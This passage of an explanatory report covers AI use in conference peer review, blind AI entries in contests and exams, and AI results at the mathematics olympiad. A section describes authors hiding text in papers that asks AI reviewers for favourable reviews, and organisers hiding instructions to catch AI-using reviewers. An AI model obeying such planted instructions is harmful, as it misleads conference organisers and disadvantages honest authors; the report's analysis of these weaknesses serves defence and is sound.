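| ICLR 2026, about 600 papers | Sem-Detect | Fully AI-generated reviews | 5% |
| ICML 2026, papers under the ban | Pangram, on a sample | Reviews with some or all AI text | 48% |
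| ICML 2026, reviewers under the ban | Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admitted any AI use | 22.5% |
| ICML 2026, reviews under the ban | Hidden instructions | Reviews containing the chosen phrases | 1.5% |

Breaches were also common under the permissive policy, where 36.5% of reviewers reported at least one forbidden use. Overwork and uncertainty about what the policy allowed were frequent reasons. About 41% had used AI to check a paper's technical correctness, which the policy neither clearly allowed nor forbade. Codeforces's rule on checking a program before submission has a similar gap. Area chairs, whose recommendations carry more weight than any one review, had no specific guidance on AI. Of the 160 area chairs who answered the survey, 47% had used it, often to polish their writing or to combine the reviewers' opinions.

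### Whether AI changes scores and acceptances

ICML's two policies also allowed a randomised experiment. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors were open to either policy, Kim and colleagues randomly switched 1,686 to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the switched papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

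They also randomly assigned one of the two policies to about 1,900 reviewers who were willing to follow either, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same papers. Across 940 papers, the average scores differed by 0.002 points.

Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In the experiment on papers, area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. That difference halved after adjustment for length and did not appear in the experiment on reviewers. Earlier research had found that people rate a review more highly when it has useless text added, so the higher ratings may not mean better reviews.

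The experiment measured the effect of a rule that many reviewers ignored. Pangram classed about 59% of sampled reviews of the switched papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the other papers, so the switch seems to have changed AI involvement in roughly 22 reviews out of 100. If AI had moved each of those 22 scores by a full point in the same direction, the average would have moved by about 0.22, and the researchers would have noticed. If it had moved each score by only a tenth of a point, the average would have moved by about 0.02, which is too little to detect.

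The experiment is even less informative about reviewers who let AI do the whole job, because they may well have done so under either policy. In a 2025 paper that *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites, Russo Latona and colleagues studied ICLR reviews without assigning anyone to a policy, and concluded that AI-assisted reviews raised scores and acceptance rates. The two results can both be right, since AI use in the earlier study was not limited to what a conference permitted. Reviewers who use AI may also differ from those who don't, a weakness that randomisation avoids. The experiment is the better guide for an organiser choosing between ICML's two policies, and it gives little reason to expect different acceptances.

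### Disclosure and responsibility at ICLR

*Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed any use and took responsibility for the output. Even research done entirely by AI needed a human author who could answer for it. A reviewer who had a model write a review from scratch would be liable for any falsehoods in it, and could also breach confidentiality by giving an unpublished paper to an outside service. Penalties included desk rejection (rejection without review) of the person's own submissions.

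When complaints about AI-written papers and reviews spread during the review period, ICLR used detectors to decide which ones area chairs should examine first. It acted only if a chair found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. LCE Group's photography contest treats detector results similarly.

This approach protects honest people well because a chair can confirm that a reference does not exist. It is less effective at enforcing disclosure, because someone who uses AI heavily, hides it and checks every reference leaves little concrete evidence. ICLR's rules therefore probably punish careless AI use more often than secret use.

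NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, relied more on a detector for its 2026 track of position papers, which argue for a view. According to Saha and colleagues, the track desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use. The organisers divided each paper into short passages and looked at the share flagged by the detector, Pangram. Even the strictest threshold required at least half to be flagged. The organisers also considered the authors' declarations and patterns in their submissions.

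Requiring many flags reduces the risk to authors who only polished their text. If each passage had a 3.1% chance of a false flag and the errors were independent, about one in six million ten-passage papers would get at least six false flags. But errors within one paper are unlikely to be independent, because a writing style that triggers a false flag on one page may trigger another on the next. Saha and colleagues had no data on how often that happens.

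### Hidden text aimed at AI reviewers

Some authors have hidden text in their papers that asks a model for a favourable review, hoping to benefit from undeclared AI reviewing. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* reports that papers at ICML 2025 contained such text. The trick exploits the fact that a model may follow instructions in the document it is reading, a weakness that ICML's organisers used a year later to catch reviewers.

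ICLR treats hiding text in a paper to request a favourable review as attempted collusion, even if it fails. If a reviewer uses a model and submits the resulting favourable review, ICLR holds both the author and the reviewer responsible. The reviewer may not have known about the text, but had a duty to judge the paper personally. A request for praise is hard to defend as a trap for lazy reviewers, because a harmless marker would work equally well.

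Newer systems have not solved the problem. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) describes an AI review system that was good at finding contradictions deliberately inserted into conference papers but was still vulnerable to manipulation. A conference that runs its own AI reviews therefore has to protect them from manipulation by text in the submitted papers. When reviewers use AI secretly, organisers cannot tell which reviews might have been affected, and papers without hidden text may lose places to papers that have it.

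### Official AI reviews

A conference can also provide AI reviews openly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, about twice as many as the year before. The association added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Authors and area chairs could therefore discount the AI review if they wished.

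Heng Li (2026) notes in *Is AI review better than human review?* that authors who answered AAAI's survey preferred the AI reviews to the human ones in most categories. They complained mainly that the AI reviews judged the big picture poorly, nitpicked and were too long. Li points out that these authors did not have to answer the AI review point by point, as journal authors normally must. He once saw AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing, and he feels sorry for the authors who had to respond to them all.

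King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, go much further than AAAI's organisers did. They conclude that, by every measure they could construct, AI reviews are now better than reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. Li objects that one of their judges was ChatGPT, which may favour reviews that resemble its own. He also thinks the other judges, who were former editors, had not read the papers closely enough to assess a review's scientific depth. Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human reports on 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

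AI has a clearer advantage in finding errors. In one experiment described by Kim and colleagues, only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw researchers had inserted in a paper, while GPT-4, now an old model, could find some such flaws. Checking false alarms can take up much of the time saved. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted false alarms on papers without inserted errors. For most systems, fewer than one flag in ten was clearly wrong, but on machine-learning papers three systems had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%. These rates come from only 15 papers in each field and leave out flags the assessors found ambiguous.

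Conferences can also keep AI feedback out of the decision. For ICLR 2027, authors could send a draft to a Google tool for a week in September and receive comments that reviewers would never see. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) say in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that this gives all authors access to a capable model. In an earlier trial at ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said that the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. The tool is useful even if the other authors got little from it, because an author can easily ignore a bad comment.

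### STOC's test of understanding

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) changed its rules more radically for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The organisers feared a flood of submissions, a larger number of mediocre papers, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own results. The last concern is specific to conferences, which exist partly so that researchers can learn from one another in person.

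The first rule limits each person to five submissions, so that the 99-member programme committee has time to discuss the papers. Authors must also put their names on their submissions. STOC had hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2023, but now argues that authors should stand behind their work and that named papers make it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.

All STOC submissions are public. The *Call for Papers* originally told authors to post each paper on arXiv, a free online archive, but the organisers later said they would post the papers themselves. They hope that making submissions public will discourage authors from sending unfinished drafts. Reviewers can also give a public paper to a model without breaching confidentiality, which was a risk under ICLR's rules.

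Authors, committee members and outside reviewers may use AI, but people remain responsible for the papers and the decisions. The call for papers required authors to disclose substantive use but not minor copy-editing. The later explanation suggests that every paper include a paragraph on AI, even if it only says that the authors used none. Reviewers must describe their use in a section of each review.

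Finally, authors must explain their paper in a 20-to-30-minute video. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should cover the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the biggest difficulties. At least one author must appear on screen and present it. AI may help with the slides and organisation but may not give the talk. Only the committee and reviewers see the video. STOC treats a paper without one as withdrawn.

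Together, these rules make it less important who or what found a proof. An author who got a theorem from a model and studied the proof until they could explain every step would have a good chance of passing. Someone who wrote the prompts and submitted the output would find the video harder. That seems a sensible distinction for a conference whose members want to learn from the speaker, but it makes an accepted paper weaker evidence that its authors could have proved the result themselves.

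The video is still an imperfect test. Authors can rehearse it, read from an AI-written script and leave out whatever they don't understand. Nobody can interrupt with a question, whereas RITSEC's organisers could question suspicious teams about their solutions. Short live interviews would reveal more than a recording, but would be hard to arrange for this many papers.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reviewed the rules in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He liked the return of authors' names and saw the video as a way to check that at least one author understood the paper. But he worried the video would disadvantage non-native English speakers and might strengthen unconscious biases, and he hoped reviewers would concentrate on the paper.

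The video instructions make that worry more serious because they allow reviewers to reject a paper solely for a poor talk, without considering its technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, and they are supposed to assess mainly the paper. Production quality does not count, but the instructions include no guidance on how to tell an author who doesn't understand a proof from one who is nervous or struggling with English. A reviewer could reduce this risk by asking questions before rejecting a paper over a poor talk.

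Fortnow also expected the five-paper limit to hurt some students with very active advisers. An adviser who already has five papers cannot be an author of a sixth, even if it is a student's only submission. Before submissions were posted publicly, authors could submit early results and extend them before publication, because reviewers were not supposed to build on unpublished work. Fortnow thought that public posting would lead some to hold papers back or use AI to complete the extensions before submitting.

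STOC's public list contains 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 submissions at each of the two previous editions. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new policies. If three committee members read each paper, each member would have to read about 50, so the committee will need a lot of outside help.

Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the limit, so the doubling doesn't prove that it failed. Submissions to ICLR tripled over the same period, from 20,000 to 60,000. However, the limit restrains only people who would have submitted more than five papers, not newcomers who each send one or two. Authors will learn the STOC committee's decisions on 1 February 2027.

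The organisers of FOCS, another leading conference in theoretical computer science, are also considering changes. After a meeting on 9 November 2026, *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio) asked researchers which of the conference's traditional goals, such as selecting the field's best papers, should remain a priority in 2027.

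## Tests in which the judges do not know an entrant is an AI

ICML's organisers caught reviewers using AI by hiding instructions in the papers. Researchers can similarly study AI-written papers by hiding them among human submissions, without telling the judges which are which.

### Why researchers hide the AI

People may play differently against a machine. In Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe, seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. Before Meta tested its agent Cicero in 2022, it ran experiments with an earlier agent in a version of the game without conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) reports that several players said they had tried to identify that agent in order to attack it. Six people who gang up on a seventh can probably beat even an excellent player, so a test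 that identified Cicero as an AI would partly have measured how people feel about bots.

The AI company DeepMind had a similar reason for hiding AlphaStar, its agent for the video game StarCraft II, in 2019. *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, a notice from the game's publisher, Blizzard Entertainment, says that DeepMind wanted opponents to use their usual mix of strategies.

Judges who know that an entrant is an AI could be biased for or against it. A referee who knows that a model wrote a paper may search it for invented references, or may be impressed that a model could write it at all.

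Blind entries also differ from the standard Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and must decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that participants did no better than chance at telling three suitably prompted AI systems from people. Because prize jurors usually aren't looking for a machine, as those participants were, a blind entry can test whether they notice one anyway and how highly they rate its work.

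Hiding an entrant's name may not conceal that it is an AI, because the work can contain clues. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* describes an experiment in which raters tried to tell AI decisions from human ones. The researchers removed statements that gave the answer away, dropped human statements of one or two words and corrected typing errors in the rest. These edits stopped raters from relying on trivial clues, but a real jury would see the typing errors.

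### What makes a blind entry informative

Suppose researchers hide ten machine-written stories among 190 human ones in a fiction prize, and the judges pick a shortlist of 25. The organiser has to agree first. Otherwise the researchers are making undeclared entries, and nobody can protect the human writers or confirm the results. The researchers then fix the number of stories, because a team that can keep submitting them will probably succeed eventually. They also decide in advance what counts as a pass, such as reaching the shortlist, because once they have seen the results they may be tempted to count a kind comment from one judge.

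Afterwards, the researchers report the results for all ten stories and tell the judges which entries were written by AI. They withdraw any successful stories before the prize publishes them, to keep AI work out of a record that readers assume is human.

Ten stories may still be too few. If the AI stories were as likely to be shortlisted as the human ones, each would have a 12.5% chance, and about 26% of such tests would end with no AI story on the shortlist. If they were only half as likely, about 48% of tests would end with at least one on it. A single shortlisted story is therefore weak evidence that AI writes as well as the human entrants.

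### The AI Scientist-v2 papers

In 2025, Sakana AI ran the best-known test of this kind. Its AI Scientist-v2 system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code for the experiments, and writes up the results as a paper. The company submitted three of these papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR workshop on negative and unexpected results in machine learning. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers agreed to the test, and a research ethics board at the University of British Columbia approved it.

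The three papers were among 43 submissions. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, write that reviewers knew some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing them. They also write that reviewers learned of the experiment only after peer review, which probably refers to the details, since the other passages clearly describe the advance warning. The warning makes this a weaker test of whether reviewers notice AI work unprompted. The opt-out may also have left reviewers who were friendlier to AI than usual.

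One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* gives the other two papers' scores as 3, 7 and 4, and 3, 3 and 3.

The company and the organisers had agreed beforehand to withdraw the papers whatever the outcome, so the organisers never made the final decision that normally follows the reviews. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers could in theory have rejected the paper, and defines passing as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. This standard is reasonable, but Sakana AI does not appear to have set it in advance.

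*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature* a year later, is the fullest published analysis of the test. It reports that the organisers thought they would in all likelihood have accepted the successful AI paper, and that the workshop's acceptance rate was 70%, compared with 32% at the main conference. If three submissions each had a 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, so a single success was easy to achieve. At most one would be accepted about 22% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the AI papers were worse than typical ones. One pass in three is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

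The successful paper tested whether a change to the training of neural networks would help them handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that it did not. When Yamada and colleagues examined the work, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, which could make the results unreliable. They also found that one figure contradicted the paper's claims. The text left it unclear which part of the network the method changed, and they warned that readers might wrongly think it was the "hidden states", the network's running memory of what it has read. One of the workshop's reviewers had made this mistake while recommending acceptance. Another recommended acceptance but chose a confidence rating that meant they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper. The reviews are decent evidence that the paper looked acceptable for a workshop, but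 much weaker evidence that its experiments were sound.

Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer, which can grade every paper the system produces without taking up anyone's time. Papers from newer models scored higher, and those from the most recent came close to the borderline for a workshop. On conference papers from 2025, the automated reviewer matched the real decisions about as well as human reviewers do. But it would have accepted 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS. It is therefore better suited to comparing versions of the system than to deciding whether a paper should pass.

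Another group submitted partly AI-written papers to ICLR's Tiny Papers track in the same year. According to Sakana AI, a rival, people had written the section on related research and polished the language. The reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers. Sakana AI's best paper had good scores but no acceptance. Each team could therefore have claimed success by choosing the measure that suited it, so researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a pass.

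King and Worthington report that the cardiology journal's comparison of AI and human reviews was also blind and covered 40 manuscripts. But the comparison did not involve putting any AI-written paper into the journal.

### Counting the attempts behind a success

Sakana AI chose the three papers it submitted from many more attempts. The system generated about 40 ideas in two batches, and the team chose three. The system then ran the whole process several times for each idea, and the team submitted the best manuscript from each set. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed, not how often it would.

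Lu and colleagues argue that without this selection the same papers would still have existed, alongside others and with more work. They are right, and this supports the claim that AI wrote the successful paper. But if the workshop had received every paper, the pass rate would probably have been lower, and the reviewers would have done much of the extra work.

If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

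1 − (1 − p)^n

An entrant with a 30% chance of passing each try has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries (1 − 0.7³). If 200 entries each have a 1% chance of winning, the chance that at least one wins is about 87%.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 18% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 64% | Over 99.9% |
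| 30% | 30% | 66% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Attempts by the same system are rarely independent. If all three papers shared a weakness that the same reviewers noticed, they would fail together, and the chance of at least one success would be closer to 30% than to 66%.

The total number of AI entries can go unreported even if nobody hides anything. The 200 entries could come from 200 people who each send one AI story to a different prize. On average two of them win and the press reports those wins, but the other 198 have no reason to announce that a jury rejected their story.

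Selection before submission has the same effect. Suppose a system made ten manuscripts for each of three ideas, and 5% of its manuscripts were good enough to pass. At least one of the 30 would be good enough 79% of the time. A team that could always identify the best manuscript for each idea could submit those three and usually report a success, although 95% of the system's output was too weak. Researchers should therefore publish how many complete outputs the system produced as well as how many they submitted.

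### Earlier tests in games and an examination

DeepMind entered AI systems anonymously in online games well before the ICLR test. Around the end of 2016, accounts called Master and Magister began beating leading professionals at the board game Go on two internet servers. On 4 January 2017, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, revealed that the accounts belonged to a new version of its program AlphaGo. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) quotes him as saying the "unofficial" games were meant to check that the prototype was working as well as DeepMind had hoped.

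The program played more than 50 games and won them all, with one possible exception, according to Scientific American. DeepMind does not seem to have announced a number of games or a pass mark beforehand, but this mattered less than in most tests because the result was so lopsided. A player with a 90% chance of winning each game would win 50 in a row only about once in 200 tries. Other players had also noticed the streak and guessed that Master was an AI, so DeepMind could hardly have hidden a run of losses on the Master account. The games were fast, however, so they do not show how strong the program was when its opponents had hours to think.

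AlphaStar's test was much more carefully planned. Players on StarCraft II's European servers could opt in to possibly being matched against it, but did not know which of their opponents it was. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues tested versions from three stages of its training. Each version played a set number of games with each of the game's three races, or factions, for a total of 360 games across all versions. The final version's ratings put it in the top league with every race and above 99.8% of ranked players.

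The blinding partly failed in DeepMind's StarCraft II test. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that after 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Replays from those accounts showed actions that a person could hardly perform. Playing an equal number of games with each race was good experimental practice, but it also made the accounts easier to identify. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly. The final version of the AI won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players.

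Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses, and perfect blinding would not have fixed this. The professional player MaNa lost five private matches to AlphaStar in December 2018, then beat a modified version in an open match the next month by exploiting an obvious flaw. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, suspects that this version lost mainly because it had trained for less time and had a new restriction on what it could see. Still, an open test may be more relevant if people will know in ordinary use that they are facing an AI.

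Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. One player suspected an account after a game, but nobody identified Cicero as an AI, even though it sometimes contradicted its own plans. Meta's researchers thought the five-minute negotiation turns helped it avoid detection, since people in a hurry make similar mistakes.

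The University of Reading used the method to test its exams in the summer of 2023. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues created 33 false student accounts and submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to five take-home psychology exams (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They submitted GPT-4's answers almost unedited and discarded none. The markers also had 1,134 scripts from real students.

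Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for possible misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two. Their sensitivity was therefore about 6% (plausibly 2% to 15%). The study gives no flag rate for the real scripts, so it can't show how often markers suspected honest students.

The AI scripts scored about half a degree class higher than the students' on average. They did worse than the students in the one final-year exam, but that exam included only three AI scripts. The comparison leaves out the four flagged scripts. Scarfe and colleagues also think it very likely that some real students used AI, in which case their marks were not a purely human baseline.

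The five tests told people different amounts beforehand.

| Test | What judges or opponents knew beforehand | Attempts | Measure of success | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master, 2016–17 | Apparently nothing | More than 50 games | Wins | DeepMind revealed the accounts |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | They might meet it if they opted in | 360 games | Rating and league | DeepMind published the results and replays |
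| Cicero, 2022 | The site took part in AI research | 40 games | Points and league rank | Meta told the players and asked for consent to publish their conversations |
| Reading, 2023 | Nothing, though university leaders approved | 63 scripts | Flags and marks | The university invited the markers to explanatory sessions |
| AI Scientist-v2, 2025 | Some papers might be AI-generated | Three papers, selected from more | Reviewers' scores | Sakana AI withdrew the papers |

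### The objection to testing people without telling them

Blind tests use people who have not agreed to take part, or who have agreed without knowing when the test will happen. Referees volunteer their time to help other researchers, and may resent spending it on a company's demonstration. Opponents can lose rating points or a place in a tournament. Some may be hurt more personally. After losing to Master, the Go grandmaster Gu Li wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players" (Fortune, 2017). He might have felt the same after an open defeat, but he would have known beforehand that his opponent was an AI.

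Researchers reply that some questions can't be answered without concealment. Meta's team expected that players who knew about Cicero would be biased for or against cooperating with it. Scarfe and colleagues could not have learned how many AI scripts ordinary marking catches if they had told the markers to expect some. This is a good argument for hiding which entry is the AI, but it doesn't always justify hiding that a test is taking place. AlphaStar's opponents and the workshop's reviewers had a general warning and a choice about taking part, and both tests still produced useful results.

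A warning also has drawbacks. StarCraft players started looking for AlphaStar, and a referee who expects AI papers may become suspicious of a clumsy paper written by a human. A contest could reduce these problems by stating in its permanent rules that it sometimes plants test entries, so that the warning doesn't point to any particular round.

Researchers can also limit the extra work they create for judges. Sakana AI and the workshop's organizers agreed on three papers to avoid overloading reviewers, and the University of Reading paid for extra markers. Explaining the test afterwards is a weaker remedy, because people can no longer decline to take part. Cicero's opponents could refuse to let Meta publish their conversations, but they had already spent an evening negotiating with an AI. Hassabis thanked the people who had played DeepMind's Go accounts, according to SiliconANGLE (2017), but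 only after the games were over.

An institution's approval does not replace the consent of the people involved. Reading's ethics lead classed the study as quality assurance that needed no research ethics submission, and the university's leaders authorised it without asking the markers. That is easier to accept from an employer checking its own examinations than from a company testing a product on strangers. But the researchers later published the work as research, which makes the classification debatable. The markers were supportive when they found out, but they may have been reluctant to complain at a meeting chaired by their head of school.

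Human entrants who lose a place to a planted entry have the strongest complaint, and organisers can largely prevent it. If two planted stories reach a shortlist of 25, the organisers can remove them and promote the next two human stories before announcing anything. A game platform can cancel the rating changes after the test. Blizzard instead told StarCraft players that a loss to AlphaStar would count as normal.

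## Openly entered AI systems at mathematics olympiads and programming finals

A company that enters an AI system openly doesn't need to mislead judges or rivals, but the result can still be hard to interpret. The best-known example is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for people under 20. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day to solve them. Each proof earns up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. The best AI systems scored 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, but the conditions changed every year, so these scores are not directly comparable.

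### The conditions that decide what a result means

vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, calls comparisons between human and computer medals more distracting than helpful. The writer, Evan Chen, graded students' work at both olympiads. He refers readers to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had explained the difficulty with an imaginary team of students. Tao gave them days instead of hours, let their leader rewrite the problems in a more convenient form, and let all six work together with calculators and textbooks. The leader submitted only the best answer to each problem, and quietly withdrew the team if the answers were poor. Students who would not win bronze under the normal rules might win gold this way.

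An AI company can do something similar at every step, so a reader needs to know several things before comparing its result with a person's.

| Condition | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Problems | Did the system attempt all the problems that people did, before solutions were public? |
| Time | Did it have the same hours, including any time people spent preparing the input? |
| Tools | Could it run code, search the internet or use software that checks proofs? |
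| Computing power | How much hardware did it use, and at what cost? |
| Attempts | How many answers did it produce for each problem? |
| Selection | Did the system choose which answer to submit, or did a person? |
| Grading | Did official graders mark the work, or people whom the company chose? |
| Announcement | Who decides what becomes public, and does that include poor results? |

Extra attempts help most when there is a way to pick out the correct ones. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of solving each of six problems. With one attempt at each, it solves all six about 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). If it makes four independent attempts at each problem and always recognises a correct one, its chance per problem rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and it solves all six about 68% of the time. If it picks one of the four at random, its chance of solving all six is still about 1.6%.

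Students also try several approaches before writing one up, so letting an AI system make multiple attempts isn't unfair in itself. But if a person picks the correct proof from the system's attempts, that person has done some of the mathematics.

With more computing power, an AI system can make more attempts or reason for longer. One research model from 2026 scored in the bronze range on the 2025 IMO problems when it answered directly, but scored 35, enough for gold, when it could use more computation on each problem.

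### The IMO from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Google DeepMind ran two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. They solved four of the six and scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that this took two to three days of computation. People also had to translate the problems by hand into a formal language. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step, so it could try many arguments and identify one that worked, whereas contestants have no such checker. At the company's request, the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the proofs by the IMO's rules.

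One of the two problems the systems failed to solve was about a snail called Turbo, who must cross a large grid containing hidden monsters and goes back to the start whenever he meets one. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. vEnhance, who helped mark this problem, could often follow students' solutions from their pictures alone. The systems may have failed partly because an argument that people naturally draw can be awkward to write in formal language.

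A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points by solving the first five problems. Their language models read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thought Google's result was much more impressive than the previous year's because a single model had achieved it without manual translation.

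IMO coordinators, the mathematicians who decide the students' marks, graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI asked three former IMO medallists to grade its own. Before the exam, the coordinators responsible for each problem write a confidential marking scheme. They and the leaders of the national teams read the students' work separately, then meet to agree on a score. The leaders make the best honest case for their students, and the coordinators try to treat every country alike. In 2025 the scheme for vEnhance's problem was so strict that he several times had to call over the person in charge of it to confirm this to a leader.

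Before the 2025 contest, Myers argued in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that an AI score would be comparable only if graders used these unpublished marking schemes. He thought companies should have arranged for coordinators to mark their AI systems' proofs after the students'. The scheme matters a good deal for partial credit, where two careful mathematicians could easily differ by a couple of points, but less for a complete proof, which should get seven points under any scheme.

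Both companies published their proofs. In the comments on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a LessWrong post, one reader examined the answers to three problems and thought they would most likely all get full marks. The prompts apparently weren't public, so outsiders couldn't check them for hints. Another commenter said that including the number 6 anywhere in the prompt for the fourth problem would by itself be cheating.

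*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by a volunteer grader (known as a coordinator), expresses scepticism about claims that coordinators had verified AI results. At the closing party, company representatives had walked around with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. The post calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of graders is very different from going through channels that all the officials endorse.

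The objection is weaker against Google than against a company that relied on a conversation at a party. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google's score and said graders had found most of its solutions easy to follow. But he also said the IMO could not confirm what methods or how much computing power had been used, or whether humans had helped.

The 2026 olympiad, held in Shanghai, seems to have had more definite conditions. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their answers within a set time. The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers did the grading. Its model, dots-note-3.0, scored 42, as did Celia, a system from the Chinese technology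 company Huawei. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got the same score.

*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0 was the lightest model in its family and that RedNote planned to make it open source. Huawei's entry, by contrast, was an agent built specially for contests, according to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026). It could translate a problem into formal language, review intermediate results, and use outside software for algebra and geometric drawing. The students had no such software, so they and Huawei's agent did not work under equal conditions, even if the time limit was the same.

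AFP also quotes Deedy Das, an investor who gave the 2026 problems to four systems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Das said all four scored 42. AFP does not say who marked the proofs or how many tries each system had, so this is weaker evidence than an official grade. It still suggests that systems from several companies could earn full marks by that summer.

| Year | System | Score | Time | Form of the problems | Graders |
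|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Two to three days | Formal language, translated by people | Two mathematicians chosen by the company |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Same as the students | Ordinary language | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | Unreleased model (OpenAI) | 35 | Same as the students | Ordinary language | Three former medallists chosen by the company |
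| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | A set limit | Apparently ordinary language | IMO organisers, according to RedNote |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | A set limit | Ordinary language, which the agent could formalise | Apparently IMO organisers |

### The dispute over the 2025 announcements

OpenAI announced its 2025 IMO score on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind waited until 21 July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that the company had respected the IMO Board's "original request" to hold back results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received their acclaim. He said the company now had permission to publish. The Express Tribune reports that the organisers had asked the companies whose results they certified to wait until 28 July.

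OpenAI was not part of that arrangement. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Both accounts could be true, in which case OpenAI did what one board member had asked and ignored a stricter condition it had never accepted.

Many graders were annoyed all the same. *IMO 2025* complains that the press focused on AI when it would otherwise probably have covered the students' achievements. That may be optimistic, since most newspapers pay little attention to the IMO in an ordinary year. But students who had trained for years still had to share the week of their medals with company publicity.

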